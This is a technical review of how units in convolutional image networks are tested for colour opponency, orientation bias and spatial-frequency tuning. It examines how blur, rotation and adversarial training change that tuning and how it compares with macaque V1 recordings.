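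In a uniform image all pixels are the same, so only the sum of a first-layer unit's weights in each channel matters. With sums $S_R$, $S_G$ and $S_B$, the total before rectification is

$$b + S_R R + S_G G + S_B B$$

Between two neighbouring corner hues, such as red and yellow, only one channel changes. The curve therefore has six straight segments, and its highest and lowest points fall on corner hues. A unit that peaks at orange must receive inputs that earlier layers have rectified.

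Harris's group used the response to a black image as the baseline. A unit is hue-opponent if at least one hue raises its output above the baseline and at least one lowers it. It is non-opponent if all the changes go the same way, and unresponsive if nothing changes. For a first-layer unit before rectification, the baseline is $b$, so the unit is opponent whenever one channel sum is positive and another is negative. The group allowed no tolerance because units differ in the scale of their outputs, so a unit with sums of 1, 1 and 0.01 is non-opponent and one with 1, 1 and −0.01 is opponent, although their responses to any hue differ by at most 0.02.

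Physiologists divide colour-opponent cells into single-opponent and double-opponent cells. Single-opponent cells respond to areas of colour, and one might be excited by red and inhibited by green, for example. Double-opponent cells respond to colour edges because their colour preference reverses from one part of the receptive field to another. *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons* defines them as spatially opponent and cone-opponent, where cone-opponent means that different types of cone (the eye's colour receptors) drive the cell in opposite directions. Johnson, Hawken and Shapley (2008), in *The Orientation Selectivity of Color-Responsive Neurons in Macaque V1*, found that single-opponent cells had no orientation preference for colour patterns, while most double-opponent cells were selective for the orientation of both coloured and black-and-white patterns.

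Harris's group called a unit double opponent if it was hue-opponent for uniform colours and spatially opponent for grey gratings. Flachot (2022), in *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, objects that grey gratings contain no colour contrast. A filter with exactly opposite red and green stripes, like the one described earlier, doesn't respond to grey gratings. If its weights in each channel also sum to zero, uniform colours don't change its output either, so it fails both tests even though it responds strongly to red-green edges. A filter with grey stripes and a slight overall preference for red over green passes both tests, yet it barely responds to narrow red-green stripes. In these experiments, "double opponent" therefore means only that a unit passed both tests.

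### Four units in a bottleneck

The network architecture came from earlier work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues. Its first two convolutional layers represent the retina, and the "ventral" layers that follow represent the visual cortex. The second retinal layer is a bottleneck with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 channels, and there are between zero and four ventral layers. Harris's group trained 300 networks on colour images from CIFAR-10, ten for each combination of bottleneck width and ventral depth. Networks trained under eight other settings bring the total to 2,490.

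Harris and colleagues began with the four bottleneck units of one network with two ventral layers. In pictures of each unit's gradient with respect to the input pixels, units 1, 3 and 4 looked like grey edge filters, and unit 2 looked like a coloured spot with a surround of another colour. The pictures were noisy, though, and the team noted that unit 1 could also be seen as a dark spot with a magenta surround.

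In the tuning curves, however, the three grey-looking units (1, 3 and 4) crossed the baseline for both gratings and hues, so they were hue-opponent. Unit 2, the colourful one, responded above the baseline to every grating and every hue. Its hue curve peaked near 240° (blue), and it preferred gratings between 0° and 45°.

A filter can look grey and still be hue-opponent, because its positive and negative weights nearly cancel, so a small difference between the channels decides the sign of each sum. The curves show these differences and the strength of the inhibition, which varied among the three units. They make clear what each unit does, but whether unit 2 counts as opponent still depends on the choice of a black baseline.

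### Where opponent units appear

In networks with narrow bottlenecks, most bottleneck units were opponent for both gratings and hues. At a width of 1, nearly 100% were hue-opponent. But each width-1 network has only one bottleneck channel, so the percentage at each depth is based on ten units.

The first ventral layer showed the reverse pattern, with few opponent units after a narrow bottleneck, and opponency returned in the second. Harris's group suggests that the first ventral layer preserves the opponent code for later layers while its own units become tuned to particular colours, but rectification may be a simpler explanation. If the bottleneck has a single channel with output $a$, a uniform colour gives each first-ventral unit a total of $b + s\,a$, where $b$ is the unit's bias and $s$ is the sum of its weights (ignoring the image border). If one colour raises $a$ and another lowers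 it, they also move this total in opposite directions, so the unit is opponent before rectification unless $s$ is zero. After rectification, such a unit can look non-opponent only if its output for black is already zero, which hides any decrease. Harris's group used totals before rectification to find the most inhibitory hue, but apparently not to classify units. Some of the difference between layers may therefore come from which units output zero for black.

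Layer position influenced opponency as well as width. Whatever the network's depth, the last convolutional layer had fewer opponent units and the one before it had more.

Before training, each unit's most exciting and most inhibiting hues were among the six corner hues. Training shifted many of these hues towards green and magenta, which became the main opponent pair. In narrow networks, they mostly stayed at the corners, so the units essentially compared colour channels. Wide networks also had units that preferred orange-red or cyan-blue, a preference that a filter applied directly to the pixels can't have.

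The control experiments changed the weights or the training images.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Random initial weights | No opponent units |
| Random weights with the mean and variance of trained filters | Some opponent units, but not organized by layer |
| Greyscale images | Spatial opponency distributed much as before |
| All hues rotated by 90° | Most preferences moved to the nearest corner hues; the orange-red peak moved by exactly 90° |
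| CIELAB input (lightness plus two opponent colour axes) | Nearly the same distribution as with RGB |
| Photographs of house numbers | Spatial opponency common in the bottleneck, colour opponency much weaker |
| ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels | Fewer opponent units; organization by layer only partial, at the narrowest widths |
| Natural scenes in six classes | Many more opponent units than with ImageNet; ventral layers alike except at width 1 |
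| Images cut into shuffled squares | Moderately less spatial and colour opponency |
| Colour channels shuffled at random | Colour opponency almost gone, spatial opponency intact |

The shuffled-channel control is the most convincing. It preserves shapes but stops any channel from having a consistent meaning, and it removes only colour opponency. Under hue rotation, most preferences stayed tied to the input channels while the orange-red peak followed the colours of the photographs, which separates the two effects.

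The result for random weights is weaker evidence that opponency is learned. If a filter's three channel sums are random and centred on zero, six of the eight possible sign combinations are mixed, so about 75% of such filters are hue-opponent before rectification. If the biases also start at zero, black produces an output of zero in every layer, and no rectified unit can fall below that baseline. This could explain why no opponent units were found. The ImageNet result is also hard to interpret, because those networks reached only 5% to 20% accuracy.

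### Colour selectivity from top-activating patches

Ivet Rafegas and Maria Vanrell measured colour selectivity in 2018 from the image patches that excite a unit most. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) describe one version of their index in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*. They average up to 100 of the patches that excite a unit most, weighting each patch by the unit's response, and find the direction in colour space along which the pixels of this average vary most. The index is the angle between that direction and the grey axis, divided by 90°, so it is 0 for purely light-dark variation and 1 for purely chromatic variation. In VGG-M, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, they counted 40% of first-layer units and 30% of second-layer units as colour selective. *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures* describes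 another version, which compares a unit's response to colour images with its response to the same images in grey.

Both versions work at any depth, including for units that don't respond to uniform colours. In the 2018 study, Rafegas and Vanrell called a unit double opponent if it was selective for two roughly opposite hues, typically red and cyan, blue and yellow, or magenta and green. Harris and colleagues object to this criterion because it doesn't measure inhibition.

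For example, let $x$ be a colour's position between cyan (−1) and red (+1), with grey at zero. A unit that computes $|x|$ responds with 1 to both red and cyan and 0 to grey. Its top patches contain opposite hues, yet no colour on this axis lowers its response below the response to grey. A unit that computes $x$ before rectification is excited by red and inhibited by cyan, so its top patches are red and it appears tuned to a single hue. Two peaks on opposite sides of the hue circle are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of opponency. Vision scientists call a mechanism with two such peaks bipolar, and *Tuning of cortical color mechanisms revealed using steady-state visually evoked potentials* describes a test for a second peak, 180° from the first, in human brain recordings.

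The patches can still provide evidence of double opponency when the two hues occupy different parts of the receptive field, which uniform colours can't show. Adding the images that produce the lowest totals before rectification would supply the missing information about inhibition. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* did something similar in monkeys and found that particular colour combinations consistently suppress neurons in V4.

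Patches also carry over the colours of the dataset they come from. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) applied the index to the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The hues of its colour-selective units correlated at 0.965 with the distribution of hues in ImageNet. The paper takes this as proof that training on captioned images had not reduced the range of colour selectivity. But the patches came from ImageNet, so the method probably produced some of the correlation.

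A hue sweep without a baseline has a similar weakness. In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk showed VGG-19, an image classifier, 100 uniform images in fully saturated colours like those in the HSL sweep. One unit responded to almost every hue except one. Its curve alone doesn't show whether that hue inhibited the unit or failed to excite it.

They reported that 7.1% of units were colour-sensitive, far below Rafegas and Vanrell's average of 32%. Flachot suggests that the choice of test images explains the gap, but the threshold for sensitivity probably matters too. They counted a unit as sensitive if the difference between its average responses to colour and grey photographs was more than twice the standard deviation of these differences in its layer. If the differences are normally distributed around zero, about 5% of units pass this threshold,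 however sensitive the layer is.

### Luminance, grey baselines and cone axes

Colours with the same HSL lightness can differ greatly in luminance, their brightness as weighted by human vision. On a standard display, pure yellow has about 13 times the luminance of pure blue. Even so, *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2019) describes the colours in its sweep as equiluminant. A unit that adds up the three channels has a total of 1 for red, green and blue and 2 for yellow, cyan and magenta, so its hue curve has three peaks even though it can't distinguish colours with the same total.

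Replacing the black baseline with mid-grey doesn't help. Opposite hues in the sweep add up to white, so they differ from mid-grey by the same amount in opposite directions. If one raises a first-layer unit's total, the other must lower it. The next table shows the effect on three units before rectification. The colours in the last column have the same channel sum as the grey.

| Channel sums (R, G, B) | HSL hues, black baseline | HSL hues, grey baseline | Equal-sum colours, grey baseline |
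|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Non-opponent | Opponent | Unresponsive |
| 3, 1, 1 | Non-opponent | Opponent | Opponent |
| 1, −1, 0 | Opponent | Opponent | Opponent |

Only the last column separates the brightness unit from the two that distinguish colours. The middle row also shows why a unit that always responds more than it does to black, like unit 2, may still be opponent relative to grey.

The baseline affects the grating test too. Relative to plain grey, every linear filter that responds to a grating is spatially opponent, because its total goes equally far above and below zero. Relative to black, the grating's average brightness also shifts the total, so the filter is opponent only if $CA > |S|$, where $S$ is the sum of all its weights and $A$ and $C$ are as defined earlier. Increasing the contrast can therefore change a filter from non-opponent to opponent.

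Isoluminant gratings, whose stripes differ in colour but not in luminance, would address several of these problems at once. For a first-layer unit, they need no new measurements. If $W_R$, $W_G$ and $W_B$ are the Fourier transforms of the weights in each channel, the response to a grating that modulates the channels in proportions $d_R$, $d_G$ and $d_B$ has the amplitude

$$\left|d_R W_R + d_G W_G + d_B W_B\right|$$

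A single-opponent unit has its largest amplitude at or near zero frequency, a uniform colour, while a double-opponent unit responds weakly there and peaks at a higher frequency. Uniform colours may be a poor stimulus for cortex as well. In *Asymmetries in hue measured behaviorally and with visual evoked potentials*, colour gratings evoked stronger responses in human brain recordings than a uniform field.

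Comparing units with animal cells also requires describing colours in a cone-based space. The red, green and blue channels are not cone signals, and pixel values are not proportional to light. On a standard display, a pixel value of 0.5 produces only about 21% of the maximum light. According to *Multiplicative modulations enhance diversity of hue-selective cells*, evenly spaced HSL hues become unevenly spaced and rotated in a cone-based colour space, with red moving from 0° to about 18°. The green-magenta axis of the bottleneck networks is therefore not directly comparable with the axes of cells in the primate visual system. Converting the stimuli to cone-based coordinates would make the comparison possible but wouldn't change what the units compute.

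### Measuring colour against luminance

Alban Flachot and Karl Gegenfurtner measured, on a continuous scale, how much a unit depends on colour relative to luminance. *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018), the first of their two studies, examined AlexNet. According to Flachot's thesis, they used a pretrained copy and trained 34 more. They described each first-layer filter by its preferred direction in a colour space. The axes of this space are the principal components of the training images' pixels, which are the uncorrelated directions in which the pixels vary. One angle gives the hue, and the other, elevation, is 0° for a filter that responds only to colour and 90° for one that responds only to luminance.

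In a simplified version of this measure, where the grey axis weights all three channels equally, the units with channel sums of 1, 1, 0.01 and 1, 1, −0.01 have elevations of 55° and 54°. These elevations are almost the same, although the opponency test gives the two units different labels.

The filters formed two groups of roughly equal size, one mainly sensitive to colour and one to luminance. The colour filters tended to lie along two perpendicular axes, but this was visible only after pooling all 35 networks. AlexNet's first layer has two halves, which originally ran on separate processors. In 32 of the 35 networks, the two groups of filters divided between the halves more than chance would predict. Networks with stronger separation tended to be more accurate (r = 0.41), but accuracy varied by less than 0.5% across the networks, so the practical benefit is small.

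In *Color for object recognition*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021) divided each unit's best patch into segments and swept the colour of one segment at a time while keeping its light-dark structure. Double-opponent units were common in AlexNet's first layer and in the fourth layer of two VGG networks. The VGG networks have smaller filters, and Flachot suggests that double opponency appears only once receptive fields are about 10 pixels wide. A segment in the wrong hue usually produced a weaker response than the same segment in grey. This is better evidence of suppression by colour than a comparison with black, because the shape and its light-dark structure stay the same.

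Colour and luminance can also combine in complex-like units. Bun and Horwitz (2023), in *Color and luminance processing in V1 complex cells and artificial neural networks*, studied such units in the second layer. Some responded to a nonlinear combination of colour and luminance, others to luminance alone, and very few to colour alone. They also reviewed the literature and found a similar distribution among V1 complex cells.

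Opponency can also be a property of a pair of units. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) trained a model to represent the colours of natural scenes with as few active units as possible. The model developed pairs of units for opposite hues, with only one unit in a pair active at a time, although the training did not impose this. If both units are silent at baseline, the test that Harris's group used would count each as non-opponent, even though together they represent an opponent axis.

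## Experiments that change the training and repeat the measurement

A sweep describes a unit as it is after training, but doesn't show what in the training made it that way. To find out, researchers train networks that differ in one respect, such as the sharpness of the training images, then show every network the same stimuli and attribute any difference in tuning to the change in training. Harris's group compared bottleneck widths in this way, and *IRIS* compared training objectives in transformers, although the training data often changed along with the objective.

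Units in separately trained networks don't correspond one to one, so an experiment has to compare distributions, such as the preferred frequencies of all the channels in a layer. These distributions differ slightly even between networks trained identically from different random starting weights. A convincing experiment therefore needs several networks per condition, and has to show that the distributions differ more between conditions than among networks trained under the same condition.

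### Rotated photographs and orientation bias

Cats and monkeys have more cortical cells tuned to vertical and horizontal than to oblique orientations, and trained networks often show the same bias. In networks, the bias could come from the training photographs, which contain more vertical and horizontal edges, or from the pixel grid and padding, which favour the same two directions. To separate these explanations, Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, trained VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs rotated by 0°, 22.5° or 45°, with four networks for each angle. They hid the photographs' straight borders with a soft circular mask and left out the usual random mirroring, which would have tilted some photographs the opposite way.

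Their test stimuli were photographs filtered to keep only a narrow band of orientations, with 48 pictures at each of 180 orientations. For each unit, they calculated the Fisher information, which measures how well its response distinguishes two nearby orientations:

$$\mathrm{FI}(\theta) = \frac{f'(\theta)^2}{v(\theta)}$$

Here $f'$ is the slope of the unit's tuning curve and $v$ is the variance of its responses to different pictures with the same orientation. Adding up the values for all units gives a curve for the layer.

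This curve peaked near vertical and horizontal in the middle and deep layers of the networks trained on upright pictures. In the networks trained on rotated pictures, the peaks moved by the same angle as the pictures, 22.5° or 45°. The preferred orientations of single units moved too, and the most sharply tuned units tended to prefer the orientations that were most common in training. Since the pixel grid, padding and architecture stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the training pictures cause most of the bias. The architecture may add a little, because untrained networks also had a weak bias towards vertical and horizontal in their last layers. In the deepest layer, this bias was less than a fifth as strong as in a standard pretrained VGG-16.

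The peaks lay about 5° to either side of the most common orientations, with a dip in between. A tuning curve is flat at its top, so a unit tuned exactly to vertical carries almost no information about small tilts. Henderson and Serences suggest that the networks may be better suited to detecting common orientations than to measuring them precisely.

The evidence about early layers is weaker. With the filtered photographs, the first four to six layers showed little or no bias. But when Henderson and Serences tested the pretrained network with gratings at 0.25 cycles per pixel, many first-layer units preferred vertical or horizontal, and the proportion of such units changed little with depth. VGG-16's first-layer filters are only 3 pixels wide, so they may have been insensitive to the low frequencies that dominate the filtered photographs. The pretrained network was trained only on upright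 pictures, so its grating results don't distinguish the effect of the photographs from that of the pixel grid.

The bias also appeared by step 50,000 of 400,000, before accuracy had levelled off. This timing would make sense if the bias helps the network classify, but the bias could equally be a by-product of early learning. By Henderson and Serences's measure, it was generally strongest at step 100,000 and then declined.

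### Blurred training images and preferred frequency

Blurring the training images changes their spatial-frequency content, just as rotating them changes their orientation content. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the contrast of a grating with frequency $f$ cycles per pixel by $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2)$, so the contrast halves when $f$ is about $0.187/\sigma$.

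| Blur, σ in pixels | Contrast halves at, cycles per pixel | Cycles per 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.187 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.094 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 5 |

In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong trained eight architectures on ImageNet in three ways. Standard training used only sharp images. In the weak-blur condition, 69% of the images were sharp and most of the rest had a blur of 1 or 2 pixels, a mixture based on measurements of how often things are out of focus in everyday tasks. In the strong-blur condition, sharp images and blurs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels were equally common.

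The standard networks preferred the highest frequencies, the weak-blur networks intermediate ones and the strong-blur networks the lowest. This is good evidence that blur in the training images lowers preferred frequencies, because the effect increased with the amount of blur and the comparison covered eight architectures. The exact preferences at the low end are less certain, since the two lowest frequencies in the sweep, 4.48 and 8.96 cycles per image, are an octave apart.

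Blur training also broadened frequency tuning in most networks, especially in the middle layers, but this result depends on how the bandwidths were scaled. Jang and Tong fitted a Gaussian on a logarithmic frequency axis and then scaled its width relative to the preferred frequency. A width on a logarithmic axis is already relative, so if they divided it by the preferred frequency, the division alone would make units that prefer low frequencies seem broadly tuned.

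This experiment used blurred images throughout training. Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence*, had earlier tested whether blur at the start is enough, since newborns see poorly and their vision sharpens over the first year. They trained one AlexNet to identify 395 celebrities and another to classify the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Both started with a blur of 8 pixels, which then fell to 4, 2, 1 and 0.

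The face network kept its preference for low frequencies and could still recognize blurry faces at the end of training. The object network's preferences shifted to higher frequencies after each stage, and it lost its robustness to blur. Jang and Tong conclude that coarse structure is enough to tell faces apart at every level of blur, but that recognizing objects as well as possible requires fine detail. Once detail became available, training changed the object network's weights to use it.

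Several controls support this. Object networks still failed to keep their robustness to blur when the pictures had the same Fourier power spectrum as the faces, so the amount of fine detail doesn't explain the difference. Networks trained to classify dog breeds, bird species, or animate versus inanimate pictures also failed to keep it. However, the main comparison didn't match the total number of training images. Jang and Tong equalized the number per category, but there were more object categories, so the object network was trained on about 12 million images at each blur level and the face network on about 4.6 million. The object network therefore had more opportunity to overwrite what it had learned from blurry images.

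In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) review a study that supports the same conclusion. The benefits of moving from coarse to fine images lasted only if some blurred images stayed in the training set.

### Early images without detail or colour

Newborns also have poor colour vision. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, simulated both limitations together to try to explain two types of cell in the early visual pathway. Magnocellular cells prefer coarse patterns and respond little to colour. Most parvocellular cells respond to colour, and parvocellular cells as a group handle finer detail.

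Each AlexNet had 48 first-layer filters of 22 × 22 pixels and was trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. The five standard networks saw sharp colour images throughout. The five "biomimetic" networks saw grey images with a blur of about 4 pixels for the first 100 epochs, then sharp colour images.

Vogelsang and colleagues measured the filters from their weights, without a sweep. Their measure of frequency is the average of all the frequencies $f$ in a filter, weighted by their amplitude $a(f)$:

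$$\bar f = \frac{\sum_f f\,a(f)}{\sum_f a(f)}$$

Unlike a preferred frequency, this average depends on the whole spectrum, so a second, weaker peak can shift it. They measured colour by how much the red, green and blue weights differed in the most colourful tenth of each filter.

The biomimetic networks, unlike the standard ones, had a group of filters with both low frequency and little colour. The group remained after 100 epochs of training on sharp colour images. It also appeared with ordinary 11 × 11 filters, with half as much training, and when the sharp phase lasted 200 epochs, the full length of standard training. This makes a chance result unlikely, but every version started with images that were both blurred and grey, so the experiment can't show how much blur and greyness each contributed.

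The object network in the 2021 experiment moved steadily towards high frequencies, while these networks, also trained on ImageNet objects, kept many coarse filters. The results are compatible if a network can shift towards high frequencies and still end up with more coarse filters than one never trained on blurred images. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, may also matter. Vogelsang and colleagues mostly used a rate ten times lower than Jang and Tong did, which could have helped preserve the early filters.

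### Adversarial training and preferred frequency

Preferred frequencies can also fall when all the original photographs are sharp. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for people to notice, that someone has calculated to make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training uses such images as training examples. It looks for the weights $w$ that minimize the error under the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$:

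$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,w)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the classification error and $\Delta$ the set of permitted perturbations. A plausible reason for an effect on tuning is that high frequencies are weak in photographs, so a small perturbation can cancel or imitate them and easily fool a network that relies on them.

In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong and colleagues compared robust and standard versions of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. They showed each network the 1,000 Gabor patches described earlier and measured the response of the central unit in each channel. For each network, they chose the layer that best predicted the responses of recorded V1 neurons, so they may have measured the robust and standard versions at different depths.

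Many units in both versions preferred the highest frequency in the sweep, 56 cycles per image. If an image spans 6.4° of visual angle, this is 8.75 cycles per degree. Only 4 of the 101 macaque cells in the comparison data from De Valois and colleagues fell in that range. Some of these units may prefer finer stripes than the sweep included, because 56 cycles is half the highest frequency that a 224-pixel image can show.

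Kong and colleagues scored the match between the units and the macaque cells as one minus the largest gap between their cumulative distributions of preferred frequency. To imitate a recording experiment, they drew 150 units at random, calculated the score, and repeated this 1,000 times.

| Network | Standard | Robust | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.763 ± 0.033 | 0.817 ± 0.032 | 0.054 |
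| ResNet-18 | 0.771 ± 0.039 | 0.790 ± 0.036 | 0.019 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the 1,000 draws. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a single draw from the robust ResNet-50 would score higher than one from the standard version about 88% of the time. For ResNet-18, this would happen about 64% of the time, not far above chance. Even 150 draws from the macaque distribution would score only about 0.95 on average, so the robust ResNet-50 closed a little under a third of the gap between the standard version's score and 0.95, and the robust ResNet-18 closed about a tenth.

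An average over 1,000 draws has very little sampling error, so the gains are real for these particular networks. But each architecture had only one robust and one standard network, and the standard deviations don't measure how much the score would change if the networks were retrained from new starting weights. A gain of 0.019 could easily be within that variation. The two architectures were also trained with different perturbation limits. The limit for ResNet-18 was half a brightness level per pixel, which allows a total perturbation only about a quarter as large as the limit for ResNet-50. This may be why ResNet-18's score rose less.

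Across 40 networks, 14 of them robust, the correlation between the score and accuracy on adversarial images was 0.54. This suggests the link isn't limited to the two ResNets, but these networks also differ in architecture, so the correlation is weaker evidence about cause than the matched pairs.

### Whether the tuning changes the behaviour

Changes in training alter behaviour as well as tuning. A common test uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that match the shape, out of all decisions that match either the shape or the texture. It is about 96% for people, while standard networks mostly follow texture. The strong-blur networks in Jang and Tong's 2024 study chose the shape more than 60% of the time. Weaker blur had only a small effect. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida also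 found only a slight reduction in texture bias after training on a mixture of sharp and blurred images (*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, 2023).

Strong blur training also made the networks somewhat more robust to adversarial images, raising accuracy from 4.5% to 12.0% in one test. Blur training and adversarial training therefore both lower preferred frequencies and increase adversarial robustness. Jang and Tong believe the shift in tuning is a key factor in the changes in behaviour, but their experiment changed the tuning only indirectly, by blurring the training images. This changes every layer, and the later layers could learn to rely on shape regardless of the first layer's preferred frequencies.

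In *Low-pass filtering improves behavioral alignment of vision models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) changed the behaviour of a large OpenCLIP model without retraining it. They blurred the test images by 2.5 pixels. The model's shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96, while its accuracy on distorted and stylized images fell from 0.78 to 0.72, the same as the human average.

The model's errors also became more like people's. Error consistency measures how often two observers are right or wrong on the same images, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy alone:

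$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Blurring raised the chance-corrected agreement between the model and people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. Two observers who are each right 72% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on about 60% of the images by chance, and a value of 0.37 means that they do so on about 75%.

The filter that Wolff and colleagues trained to maximize error consistency also passed mainly low frequencies. They argue that blurring works because it approximates what reaches the visual cortex when people see an image for only 200 milliseconds, as participants did in these tests. The rise in shape bias is less surprising than the rise in error consistency, because blurring removes much of the texture that a model could use instead of shape.

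The model's weights didn't change, so its units kept the same tuning to their immediate input. But a sweep of gratings passed through the blur would give different tuning curves. At 56 cycles per image, the blur leaves less than a thousandth of a grating's contrast, so units that preferred such fine stripes would appear to prefer coarser ones or stop responding. The experiment is direct evidence that high frequencies in the input make the model's behaviour less human, and it shows that a network can behave more like people without learning new filters.

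Vogelsang and colleagues came closer to testing the units themselves by removing first-layer filters from the trained networks in order of colour sensitivity. Removing less than 25% of the filters, starting with the least colour-sensitive, eliminated the biomimetic networks' shape bias, while removing the same share of the most colour-sensitive filters had much less effect. The networks therefore depend on the least colour-sensitive filters for their shape bias. However, removing those filters also reduced ordinary classification accuracy more than removing the most colour-sensitive ones, so part of the effect may be general damage.

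New filters don't always improve performance, either. An earlier study found that early blur produces larger receptive fields and suggested that these improve face recognition. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) tested this explanation and found no advantage to starting with blurry images. To isolate the first layer's effect, one could copy that layer from a blur-trained network into a new one, freeze it, and train the remaining layers on sharp images only. If the new network still favoured shape, the first-layer tuning would be enough to produce the bias.

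## Comparisons with recorded neurons in primary visual cortex

Kong and colleagues compared their networks with macaque cells on a single property, preferred frequency. A layer can match V1 on one property and differ on all the others, so broader tests compare many properties with published recordings. One such test is part of Brain-Score, a public platform that scores networks against primate brain recordings and behaviour. Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, describe it as a comparison of 22 properties in seven groups. Three groups cover orientation tuning, spatial frequency tuning and receptive field size. The other four are response magnitude, response selectivity, surround modulation and texture modulation. Response magnitude is how strongly a cell responds, and response selectivity is how much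 it favours some pictures over others. Surround modulation is how much the response falls when a grating grows beyond the size that produces the strongest response. Texture modulation is how much more strongly a cell responds to a natural-looking texture than to noise with the same spatial frequencies.

### Sampling units as an electrode samples cells

The test treats each unit as if it were one recorded cell. Many other comparisons use regression to predict each cell's responses from a weighted mixture of thousands of units, so the predictions can be accurate even if no single unit resembles a cell.

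The experimenter first chooses a network, a layer to stand for V1, and a field of view (the degrees of visual angle that the input image covers). The experimenter then uses small gratings at different positions to find units with receptive fields centred on the test location, and tests these units with 450 pictures of textures and noise, and with 4,512 larger gratings that vary in orientation, frequency, phase and size.

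Network outputs aren't in spikes per second, so the test rescales them with one multiplier and one offset for the whole layer. These set the median response to grey to 0.82 spikes per second and the median of the strongest grating responses to 33.8, matching the macaque values. The test later scores the distribution of those same strongest responses, so the rescaling builds in some of the agreement on response magnitude. Nearly all candidates did well on that property. The offset can also shift the F1/F0 ratio and the orientation indices.

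For each property, the test draws as many units as the physiologists had recorded cells, sorts them into the same histogram bins, and calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{1 - D_{\text{units}}}{1 - D_{\text{cells}}}$$

$D_{\text{units}}$ is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the units and the cells, divided by the largest gap that any distribution could have from the cells. $D_{\text{cells}}$ is the gap expected between two samples of cells. If $D_{\text{units}}$ is 0.20 and $D_{\text{cells}}$ is 0.05, the score is (1 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.05), or 0.84. At a score of 1, the units differ from the cells no more than a second sample of cells would. The test averages each property's score over 1,000 draws, then averages the property scores within each group, and then averages the seven group scores into a composite.

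### No layer matches every property

The test covered 736 candidates, made from early and intermediate layers of 13 networks with four fields of view between 4° and 10°. For each property, at least one candidate scored 0.9 or better, and only three properties had a best score below 0.95. However, no candidate matched all 22 properties, and the highest composite score was 0.81. Each property's best score is the best of 736 attempts, so it is a poor guide to how a typical layer scores. The median scores ranged from 0.41 for the diameter of the suppressive surround to 0.96 for preferred orientation.

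Part of the problem is that different properties match at different depths. Texture modulation grows with depth, but the best layers for texture aren't the best ones for receptive-field size. Candidate layers that scored well on the grating size that gives the largest response tended to score badly on one of the texture measures (correlation −0.59).

A classical model built from Gabor filters reached a composite score of 0.90. It has 128 simple-like and 128 complex-like channels, followed by divisive normalization, which divides each response by the activity around it. But its designers took the filters' orientations, frequencies and envelope shapes from macaque recordings by De Valois's group and Ringach, which also supply some of the distributions used for scoring. They also took the strength of surround suppression from published recordings, and reported the best of 80 versions. Gabor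 filters can therefore reproduce many V1 statistics when the model's parameters come from V1 recordings, whereas the networks reached 0.81 without parameters taken from V1. A Gabor model with evenly spaced parameters scored only 0.70, below many of the network layers.

The developers also tested whether a better match to V1 goes with more human-like behaviour. For each of the 52 combinations of network and field of view, they took the layer with the highest composite V1 score and compared the network's pattern of difficulty across images with people's in an object-recognition task. The two scores correlated at 0.79. The score for orientation tuning alone was negatively correlated with human-like behaviour, and the score for response selectivity was nearly unrelated to it. The 0.79 correlation is weaker evidence than it would be with 52 independent networks, because the combinations use only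 13 sets of weights and the field of view can affect both scores.

### The field of view sets every spatial frequency

If $N$ pixels span a field of view of $V$ degrees, a frequency in cycles per pixel converts to cycles per degree as follows:

$$f_{\text{degree}} = f_{\text{pixel}} \cdot \frac{N}{V}$$

The next table applies this to a 224-pixel input. The last column uses the 51-pixel receptive field of AlexNet's second layer.

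| Assumed field of view | Pixels per degree | 0.1 cycles per pixel becomes | 51 pixels become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 56 | 5.6 cycles per degree | 0.91° |
| 6.4° | 35 | 3.5 cycles per degree | 1.46° |
| 8° | 28 | 2.8 cycles per degree | 1.82° |
| 10° | 22.4 | 2.2 cycles per degree | 2.28° |

The same units can therefore seem to prefer frequencies that are too high or too low for V1, depending on how wide the image is assumed to be in degrees of visual angle. If Kong's group had assumed 10° instead of 6.4°, for example, the highest frequency they tested would have been 5.6 cycles per degree instead of 8.75. The assumed width doesn't affect the finding that robust networks prefer lower frequencies than standard ones, but it does affect which of the two is closer to macaque cells.

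Changing the field of view can't correct every mismatch. A grating of 0.1 cycles per pixel fits 5.1 cycles into the 51-pixel receptive field in every row of the table. If the receptive fields of V1 cells with that preferred frequency span only two cycles, the layer can't match them in both frequency and size.

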